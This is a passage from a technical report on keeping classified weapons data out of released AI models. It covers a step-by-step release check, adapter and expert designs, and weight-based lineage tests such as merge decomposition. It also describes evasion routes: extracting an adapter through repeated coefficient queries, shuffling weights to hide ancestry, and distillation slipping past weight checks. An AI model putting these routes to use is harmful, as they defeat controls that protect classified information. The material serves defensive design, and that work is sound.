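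The safest arrangement is a separate server for each set of access rights, holding only the adapters that all its users may see. A wrong adapter number then produces either an error or another adapter the user is allowed to see. Each server needs its own copy of the base model in memory, so with a 70-billion-weight model, five groups would need about 700 gigabytes instead of 140, and some of the machines would be idle much of the time. The extra hardware is probably justified for weapons data, but probably not for a project whose members mostly share the same access.

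### A release check, step by step

A release check should start by assuming that the candidate may not be published, and each step should be able to stop the release. The following sequence applies to a model that the laboratory believes is unclassified and keeps on the unclassified side.

1. **Freeze the files.** Staff copy what they intend to publish into an empty folder, and software writes a manifest. The release stops if the folder contains an unlisted file, a hidden directory or saved optimizer state.
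2. **Find the record.** Software looks up the candidate's root hash in the registry. The release stops if there is no entry, or if someone has withdrawn the model.
3. **Trace the ancestry.** The release stops if the search of the lineage graph finds a classified ancestor or a gap.
4. **Copy the candidate up.** The remaining tests use classified material, so a copy goes to the classified side, where software compares its hashes with those of classified models. A match stops the release, unless the matching tensor also belongs to a public model.
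5. **Test the weights.** The release stops if a comparison of weights suggests a parent that the history does not include.
6. **Question the model.** Cleared specialists try to make it produce weapons data. One classified answer stops the release. They also consider whether its unclassified training data add up to a classified compilation.
7. **Decide.** An authorized classification official and a release manager both have to sign the manifest. Either can stop the release by refusing.
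8. **Publish the approved files.** Employees have no passwords for the laboratory's public accounts. An automated service uploads the files after hashing them once more, and stops if any hash differs from the signed manifest.

The copy sent to the classified side for testing stays there, and only the decision comes back. The hash shows that the files on the unclassified side are identical to the ones the specialists tested. The laboratory can therefore test a model against classified information without making an exception to the one-way rule for weights.

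Steps 2 and 3 rely on the same records, so a missing entry can undermine both. Steps 5 and 6 are valuable because they examine the model itself, but they are also the least certain. Passing them should never make up for a gap found in step 3, even under deadline pressure.

AC-22, the SP 800-53 control for public release, requires an organisation to name the people who may post information publicly, review content before it is posted, and check what is already public. A laboratory could meet the last requirement by regularly downloading its published models and comparing them with the signed manifests, though this would reveal a wrong upload only after release.

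### Reviews before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, it trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

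OpenAI designed these reviews to catch misbehaving models and misuse. A weapons laboratory would have to add lineage checks, but the stages fit its problem well. The review before staff use is the time to ask who has a need to know for everything in the training data. Companies without secret data have less reason to ask this. Being able to stop a model quickly would also help with a serving error.

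Lineage can be recorded even earlier, at the start of training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The same timing suits lineage because the engineer still knows which checkpoint and datasets the job will use, and can correct a mistake without losing any work.

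### A skipped test

Release reviews work only if people cannot publish without them. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a model fine-tuned from Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, and withdrew it within hours. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said they had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity testing and were unfamiliar with the new release process because they had not released a model for months. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, according to a report from The Information reposted by Slashdot.

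404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model by then. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, was serving it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". Anyone looking for stray copies by searching OctoAI for "WizardLM" could have missed it.

Microsoft had the right rule, and its staff were apparently willing to follow it, but no technical barrier stopped the researchers from uploading the weights without the board's approval. Step 8 above is meant to supply that barrier, and CM-5 is the corresponding control. The team's explanation also suggests that a rarely used procedure is a weak safeguard if it depends on people remembering it, and a weapons laboratory may publish models less often than Microsoft.

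None of the three incidents involved classified weights. The Los Alamos disks were supposed to hold classified data but did not exist, and the other two incidents were failures at commercial companies. The incidents show how capable organisations get inventory, routing and release wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a weapons laboratory would make the same mistakes.

### Keeping the adapter detachable

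Many of these checks exist because merging makes classified knowledge hard to separate from the rest of the model. A laboratory could instead forbid merging and keep that knowledge in a removable component.

The adapter is the simplest component. If it stays separate from the base model, the base model on the server keeps its public hash, so comparing hashes confirms that no one has changed the base model. Removing the adapter also removes everything it learned. Keeping it separate adds little computation, about 0.8% more multiplications in the earlier rank-16 example.

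The main drawback of keeping the adapter separate is that the laboratory has to select it correctly for every request. The adapter also remains small enough to email, and it has to be retrained when the laboratory moves to a better base model. Some software accepts only complete models, which will tempt engineers to merge the adapter into the base model. The rule has to cover training as well as merging. If an engineer trains a second adapter while the classified one is attached, or fine-tunes the base model on the combined system's answers, the classified adapter becomes an ancestor of the result even without a merge.

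### Separate expert modules

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, keeps each dataset's contribution in a much larger removable part. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, used a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains several alternative networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them for every token. If the experts are M₁, M₂ and so on, and r(x) holds the router's scores for input x, the layer computes

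y = Σ softmax(r(x)ᵢ) Mᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

In FlexOlmo, each data owner freezes a public model and trains one new expert beside the public one, whereas developers normally train all the experts together on all the data. Because every owner's expert learns to work with the same public expert, the experts also work reasonably well with one another when combined in one model. Each owner also contributes one row of the router. The operator can opt out of a dataset by removing its expert and its row.

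FlexOlmo combined a public expert with seven others trained on data such as news, code and academic papers, which stood in for private collections. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining separately trained models. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

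Making experts removable takes a lot of storage and training text. The full model has 37 billion weights, 20 billion of them active for each token, while the public model has 7 billion. Each added expert therefore has about 4.3 billion weights and takes up 8.6 gigabytes at 16 bits, roughly a hundred times the size of the 80-megabyte adapter described earlier. The researchers trained each expert on 50 billion tokens. Sandia's initial contribution to the federated project was about 150 million tokens, so nobody knows whether a weapons laboratory would have enough text to get similar results.

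An expert can also leak its training data while it is attached. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave models the first 32 tokens of each, and sampled ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
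| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Separate model trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |

The researchers consider leakage this small acceptable for some owners and recommend differential privacy for sensitive data. With weapons data, 0.7% of 10,000 reports would be 70, so a model with the expert attached still has to stay on the classified side.

The guarantee of complete removal does not fully hold for classified use if the operator runs the optional last step, which tunes the router on public documents resembling each owner's private data. A classifier trained on the private data picks those documents, and the tuning adjusts the public expert's row along with the others. If the operator later removes a classified expert, the remaining rows still carry a slight trace of that selection. The trace is probably far too faint to reveal a design, but under a high-water mark rule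 the remaining model would be classified. A laboratory could keep a copy of the untuned router and restore it after a removal, or it could skip the tuning. Skipping it would have lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

### Leaving the documents outside the model

Keeping classified data in a document store avoids training a model on it. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in the store and adds them to the model's prompt.

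Retrieving reports through a search program suits the Department of Energy's need-to-know rule better than any trained component can, because the program can check a user's rights to each report before including it. The laboratory can delete a report or change its classification the same day. It can also tell a user which reports an answer came from.

The model can then use only the reports that the search finds. A question such as "how does yield usually depend on this feature?" may need a pattern spread over hundreds of test reports, and a search that returns ten pages will miss most of it. The server also has to process about 7,500 extra tokens per question for those ten pages (at 3,000 characters a page and four characters a token). Engineers may also be tempted to train on the logs of classified prompts and answers. If an engineer fine-tunes a model on six months of saved conversations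 to improve its style, the reports enter the weights after all.

A document store is the better default for looking up facts because it creates no new classified weights to track. Training makes sense when the laboratory needs a model to learn the habits and patterns of a field, and a detachable adapter is then the least burdensome place to store them. FlexOlmo's experts may become attractive for very large collections. Merging is hardest to justify because it makes serving only slightly simpler, while the merged model looks like an ordinary copy of the base model but is permanently classified.

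## Testing a model's ancestry from its weights

When lineage records are missing or wrong, the weights can still show where a model came from. Published tests can usually identify the base model. A laboratory that has kept all its adapters can also estimate how much of each one a merged model contains. This should work for merges of ordinary strength, but a weak merge can't be distinguished from the model's other changes, and some kinds of descent leave no trace in the weights.

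### What modelDNA measures

A fine-tuned model keeps most of its base model's weights almost unchanged, while models trained separately have unrelated weights at any given position. modelDNA, which Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, checks for this inheritance by sampling the weights. For each weight matrix, it hashes a fixed seed with the matrix's role and layer number, and uses the result to pick 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive entries, or 524,288 entries in total. This is about 3% of a 4096 × 4096 matrix. The positions don't depend on the weights' values, so the tool reads the same places in any two models of the same shape. For a 7-billion-weight model, this takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes of downloads, instead of 15 gigabytes.

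The tool compares four signals:

| Signal | What the tool compares | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the weights | Standard deviation of each attention and MLP matrix, layer by layer | Survives fine-tuning, long further training and merged adapters |
| Small vectors | Biases and normalization settings | Survives heavy training |
| Sampled weights | Cosine similarity of the entries at the chosen positions | Gives the cheapest clear answer for ordinary fine-tunes |
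| Singular values | The 32 largest in some of the layers | Survives reordering of a matrix's rows and columns |

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

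A small statistical model turns the four signals into a probability that one model descends from another. The tool identifies a parent when that probability is at least 0.90 and reports a probability from 0.50 up to 0.90 as unresolved.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 public models whose makers had documented the parent model, comparing each with eight candidates. They scored 13 of the models, and the tool identified the right parent for each with a probability of at least 0.94. The highest probability for any of the 107 unrelated pairs was 0.66.

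Thirteen models are too few to show that the tool rarely misses a parent. If it missed 20% of parents, it would still get 13 out of 13 about one time in 18. The developers also deliberately left out two hard cases. The tool returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and noted the different layer counts. It gave no verdict for the other case, a copy in a packed 4-bit format.

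The test also addressed only which public family a model belonged to. A weapons laboratory usually knows which public model its release candidate started from, such as Llama 3.1 8B, but needs to find out whether somebody has merged a classified adapter into the candidate.

### Reading a merge recipe from the weights

modelDNA's merge decomposition comes much closer to answering this. It starts from the formula for a merge given earlier, in which the merged weights θ are the base model's weights θ₀ plus each task vector τ times its coefficient c. Subtracting the base model leaves

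d = θ − θ₀ ≈ c₁τ₁ + … + c_Nτ_N

If the task vectors are known, only the coefficients are missing. Software chooses the ones that make the squared difference between the two sides as small as possible. With a single task vector, the answer is

c = (τ · d) / (τ · τ)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. With several, the software solves one equation for each parent *i*:

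(τᵢ · τ₁)c₁ + … + (τᵢ · τ_N)c_N = τᵢ · d

A model with three weights has base weights θ₀ = (5, 2, −3) and task vectors τ₁ = (1, 0, 1) and τ₂ = (0, 2, 0). Someone merges both task vectors into the base and gets θ = (5.5, 2.5, −2.5), so d = θ − θ₀ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The task vectors don't overlap, so the single-vector formula recovers each merge coefficient separately, with c₁ = (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 and c₂ = (2 × 0.5)/4 = 0.25.

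Subtracting the base model first is essential. The full weights of models fine-tuned from the same base typically have cosine similarities above 0.99, so many different merge recipes fit about equally well. The task vectors left after subtraction are usually close to perpendicular, which makes the contributions easy to separate. The calculation also works on a sample of the weights, because an ordinary merge combines the entries at each position separately.

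Bin Adil and Aamir tried the method on three public models with known histories.

| Model | Known history | What the fit recovered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | Two parents, in shares that vary by layer | The attention shares to within 0.048, with a correlation of 0.999 | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | Three parents at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | Ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descends from Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch-7B and about 0 for two decoys | Single parent |

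The fit for NeuralPipe's MLP layers was slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.970. The only visible error was in the lowest layer, where the two parents are nearly identical and no method could distinguish their shares.

The verdicts depend on the gain. The best single parent leaves some of the difference unexplained, and the gain is the share of that remainder that a mixture of parents can explain. An exact merge has a gain near 1, and further training lowers it to about 0.4. A model that isn't a merge still has a gain of about 0.25 if it is closely related to the candidate parents, because adding another parent always improves the fit a little. The tool therefore calls a model a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30.

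Monarch-7B's gain was 0.219, although the recovered coefficients were within 0.011 of the published ones. Its developer had used DARE, which discards entries at random and so adds noise that no mixture of the parents can reproduce. Two of the parents also had very similar task vectors, with a correlation of 0.987. A laboratory that looked only at the test's verdict, and not at the coefficients, would have missed the merge.

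### Tests that identify the family but not the adapter

The centered residual signatures that Thakur and Khoury published in August 2026 are harder to fool. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the model's running state. Within a block, one matrix W_in takes the state into a wider layer of hidden units, and another, W_out, brings the result back. The method multiplies the two and removes the part that all trained models of this kind share:

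M = W_out W_in

E = M − (tr M / d) I

Here tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and d is now the model's width. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' E matrices. Shuffling the hidden units reorders the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way, so the product M stays the same.

On small GPT-2-style models, fine-tuned descendants scored 0.98 against their parents and heavily pruned ones at least 0.855, while independently trained models scored about 0.003. Among public models, Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 against its chat version and 0.0004 or less against seven unrelated models of the same shape.

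A base model with a rank-8 adapter merged into it scored 0.998 against the original. A score that high helps prove that someone copied a base model, but it is a problem for a release check, because it shows that merging in an adapter hardly changes the score. Thakur and Khoury did find that the score rose and fell with a model's share of a merge, but they mixed small networks with no common ancestor, in steps of 25%.

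Many similarity scores barely vary among models that share a base. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) applied four such scores to nine pairs of models with a shared base, and every result was between 0.997 and 1.000. Their alternative, subspace alignment, compares the directions of each weight matrix's 256 strongest components and concentrates on the worst matches. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.976 after training on a tenth of a public instruction dataset and 0.889 after training on all of it. The score roughly measures how far a model has moved from its base, but it can't identify the data that caused the change.

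Another method compares behaviour as well as weights. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, published in January, build a third model from a suspected parent P and child C:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

The "evolution model" should contain whatever the child model lost or changed during fine-tuning. The parent, child and evolution models all answer the same 300 prompts. A trained network then turns the answers into vectors and checks whether the child and the evolution model together match the parent. For the Llama 3.1 8B family, the method found 97% of true descendants and wrongly accepted 2% of unrelated models. At that rate, comparing a clean model with 1,000 possible parents would produce about 20 false alarms. The researchers tested complete fine-tuned or merged models from Hugging Face, so the figures don't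 show how well the method would find one small adapter in a merge.

### Rebuilding a family tree

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen also tried to recover the whole lineage graph at once in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024). They linked models whose weights were close together. To decide which of two was the parent, they measured how many extreme values the weights had, a number that tends to fall during fine-tuning. On collections of 105 image models, they got 94% of the links right after full fine-tuning, 96% to 100% with low-rank adapters, and 83% when a collection contained both. Each model in their trees has only one parent, and they left merges to future work.

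Progress since then has mostly been on models whose weights are unavailable. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training text, and its descendants inherit some of this effect. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) used these probabilities to identify the right parent 74% of the time, compared with a chance rate that was mostly about 17%. Their November method also excludes merges. These trees could help a laboratory fill gaps in the records of ordinary fine-tunes, but about one in four of the proposed parents was wrong, so investigators should treat them as leads and not record them as facts in the lineage graph.

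In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Vasilakos (2026) fingerprints the computation a model carries out and reports that the fingerprint still identifies related models after merging, pruning and reordering. As with centered residual signatures, this robustness mainly helps identify a model's family.

### A developer with every adapter on file

Companies investigating a rival's model rarely have its possible parents. A weapons laboratory can have all its own adapters, which makes merge decomposition much more useful to it. A check could go like this:

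1. Software confirms the base model from the sampled weights, then subtracts that model's full weights from the release candidate's.
2. It fits the difference as a weighted sum of every adapter on file, including the unclassified ones.
3. It compares each classified adapter's coefficient with the range that clean models produce.
4. It looks for structure in whatever the fit leaves unexplained.

The last step could detect an unregistered adapter. Horwitz and colleagues point out that merging in a rank-r adapter changes a weight matrix by a matrix of rank at most r. If the unexplained part of a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16 large singular values and the rest are close to zero, an unregistered rank-16 adapter is the likely cause. Full fine-tuning would hide this pattern because it changes a matrix in thousands of directions.

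Comparing 1,000 rank-16 adapters with 64 matrices each takes about 17 trillion multiplications, which one modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

Leaving an adapter off the list can distort the fit. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested the model AlphaMonarch with its more distant ancestors on the list but not its parent, their tool assigned a coefficient of 0.44 to a grandparent. The laboratory has to keep the weights of withdrawn adapters because it cannot test for an adapter it has deleted. Keeping them conflicts with the Department of Energy's instruction to keep obsolete nuclear weapon data to a minimum. One well-protected archive copy of each adapter seems a reasonable compromise, if the classification office accepts testing as a reason to keep it.

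### The smallest merge that would show

In this example, an adapter's task vector for one 4096 × 4096 matrix has size 1, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Someone merges it with coefficient c into a model whose other changes to that matrix, v, have size 10. Then

d = cτ + v

Since τ · τ = 1, the single-vector formula gives

estimated c = c + τ · v

The error is τ · v, the overlap between the adapter and all other changes to the model's weights. If the two point in random directions, the overlap averages zero and its typical size is 10/√n, where n is the number of entries. A sample of m entries gives a typical error of 10/√m.

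| Entries compared | Typical error in c | A merge at c = 0.01, as a multiple of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The full matrix, 16,777,216 | 10/4,096 ≈ 0.0024 | 4.1 |
| A sample of 524,288 | 10/724 ≈ 0.014 | 0.7 |

A 1% merge into this matrix would therefore be detectable in the full weights but not in the sample. modelDNA's merge fit uses about 500,000 sampled weights for a whole model, so it would have a similar problem. A laboratory has the complete files, so it doesn't need to sample to reduce downloads.

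Combining all 64 matrices that the adapter changes would reduce the random error by another factor of eight, if the sizes were similar in each matrix. The error also shrinks if the other changes are smaller. If those changes come from adapters on file, the fit can account for them and remove most of v.

### Why real updates are less favourable

Real updates point in slightly similar directions. *Mostly Reading* compared all 11,175 pairs of 150 document adapters and found an average cosine similarity of 0.0066. Random updates of the same shape would average zero, with a spread of about 0.00002. Even the least similar pair was above zero by 192 times that spread.

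The other changes in the example are ten times the size of the adapter, so an overlap of 0.0066 would shift the estimate by 10 × 0.0066 = 0.066. A model with no connection to the classified adapter would appear to contain 6.6% of it, several times the 1% merge the laboratory is looking for. Combining more matrices doesn't cancel the shift, because it has the same sign in most of them.

The laboratory could subtract the average shift measured on models it knows to be clean. But the overlap also varied from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 0.0012, so an error of about 0.012 would remain after the correction, which is still larger than 0.01. With real updates, a 1% merge would probably go unnoticed even in the full weights, unless the laboratory could account for most of the other changes.

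Adapters trained on similar documents overlapped only slightly more than other adapters did. Similarity between documents explained about 1.5% of the variation in overlap. Adapters trained on two sets of weapons reports should therefore be easy to tell apart, though two versions of the same adapter may not be.

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that the error could be much larger. It analysed 500 adapters for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model and found that 16 or fewer directions in each layer held most of their information. If updates were confined to 16 directions on each side of a matrix, they could differ in only 16 × 16 = 256 independent ways, and the typical error in the example would be 10/16, or about 0.6. The very small overlaps among the document adapters are hard to reconcile with this result, perhaps because the two studies used different adapters and measures.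 A laboratory should measure the overlaps among its own adapters before it trusts any detection limit.

The bf16 rounding described earlier can weaken a faint merge further. At c = 0.01, an adapter entry of 0.001 changes the weight by only 0.00001. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) calculates that a change of this size would be lost on 88% of the weights in one part of a robot-control model. If the merge makes larger changes at the same time, rounding applies to the total, so it blurs the adapter's contribution rather than erasing it.

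Quantization can change a model's weights more than light fine-tuning does. The 4-bit Mistral copy's similarity of 0.998 corresponds to rounding errors about 6% as large as the weights. One lightly fine-tuned model in the modelDNA tests had a similarity of 0.9998 to its parent, which corresponds to a total change of about 2%. The laboratory should therefore run the comparison on the 16-bit model, before anyone quantizes it.

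### Setting the threshold for a release check

Bin Adil and Aamir tuned modelDNA to avoid false accusations. For example, if the tool can't measure a signal, it fills in the average value for unrelated models. A release check has to avoid missing related models instead, so the laboratory needs to change the tool's verdicts and threshold.

A release should pass only if the comparison was completed and showed no sign of a classified adapter. A result of "unresolved", "insufficient evidence" or "no match" should stop the release. The tool returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, a real descendant with extra layers. If a laboratory knows that a candidate started from a particular base model, a failure to match that base model means something unrecorded has happened.

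For small adapters, the check should test each coefficient against its expected error rather than use the gain. In the example above, an adapter merged at full strength accounts for only about 1% of the candidate's squared difference from its base model, so the gain would be far below 0.30.

The following table shows the trade-offs of a check designed to catch 99% of merges at a given strength. It assumes the remaining error of 0.012 from the previous section and that errors follow a bell curve.

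| Merging coefficient to catch | False alarms per 1,000 adapters, for a clean model |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 930 |
| 0.05 | About 33 |
| 0.10 | Almost none |

A threshold low enough to catch 1% merges is useless because it flags nearly everything. Ordinary merges use much larger coefficients. Averaging eight models gives each a coefficient of 0.125, and developers often use 0.5 or more, so a check set to catch 0.10 should find most accidental merges with few false alarms. It should also flag negative coefficients, since subtracting an adapter still leaves its numbers in the file. These figures are only a rough guide because they rest on one set of overlaps and an invented size of 10.

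### Where to run the comparison

The comparison needs the classified adapters' weights, so it has to run on the classified side. A release candidate can move up for testing under the one-way rule, and only the verdict should come back.

Sending fingerprints down to the unclassified side would be unsafe. modelDNA's fingerprints are a particularly clear case because they contain actual weights. A sample of 32 blocks from a matrix 4,096 entries wide includes about a hundred complete rows. Every row of a rank-16 update is a combination of the same 16 rows of A, so a hundred rows of the task vector would normally be enough to work out all the directions in A. Anyone with the public base model and a sample from the merged model could subtract the matching base weights from the sample and recover much of this information, apart from rounding error.

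The test should report only "pass" or "stop", not the coefficients. If an insider submitted a model that differed from the base in a single weight, the single-vector formula would return a coefficient proportional to the classified adapter's entry at that position. The insider could repeat this to read out the adapter one number at a time. A "pass" or "stop" verdict reveals at most one bit per submission. Submissions could also be limited, which would hardly inconvenience honest employees, since few of them would submit thousands of models.

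### Descent that the weights do not show

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, student models trained from scratch agreed with their teachers' top prediction 79% of the time but had a lineage score of about 0.002, the same as unrelated models. If a laboratory fine-tunes a public model on a classified model's answers, comparing weights will correctly identify the public model as an ancestor, but not the classified one.

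Tests that compare models' behaviour can sometimes link a distilled copy to its source. Shang and colleagues distilled stolen image classifiers into smaller networks, then distilled those networks back into the original architecture and tested the resulting copies. The protected model was 90% accurate, and their method identified 76% of the copies when the smaller network was 65% accurate and 36% when it was 49% accurate. These rates are too low for the test to replace a record of which model generated the training data.

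Further training gradually weakens the evidence. CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 trained further on a large amount of text, mostly code, had a lineage score of only 0.336 against Llama 2, compared with 0.995 for the chat version. Shang and colleagues found that similarity for image classifiers peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 between parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 across two generations, and 0.39 to 0.45 across three. Further training also makes a merged adapter harder to find. It may leave the adapter's contribution in place, but it adds to v, and doubling v doubles the error in the estimated coefficient.

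Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can usually do so. Shuffling the hidden units doesn't affect a model's answers, but it removed more than 93% of the ordinary cosine similarity between four public models and their fine-tuned versions. Thakur and Khoury's centered residual signatures survived the shuffling. When they attacked their own method on small networks, however, they lowered the score to the level of unrelated models while increasing the networks' error by only 1.5%. Ordinary software can also reorder weights when nobody is trying to hide anything. A common conversion program rearranges some attention matrices in Llama-type models, and a check would fail on these innocent files unless it first reversed the change, as modelDNA does.

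Finding a model's ancestor also doesn't show what anyone could extract from the model. Two merges might each contain a classified adapter with a coefficient of 0.5, yet only one might output a design parameter. A distilled model with a coefficient of zero might output the same parameter in its first answer, so specialists still have to question a release candidate that passes the weight comparison.
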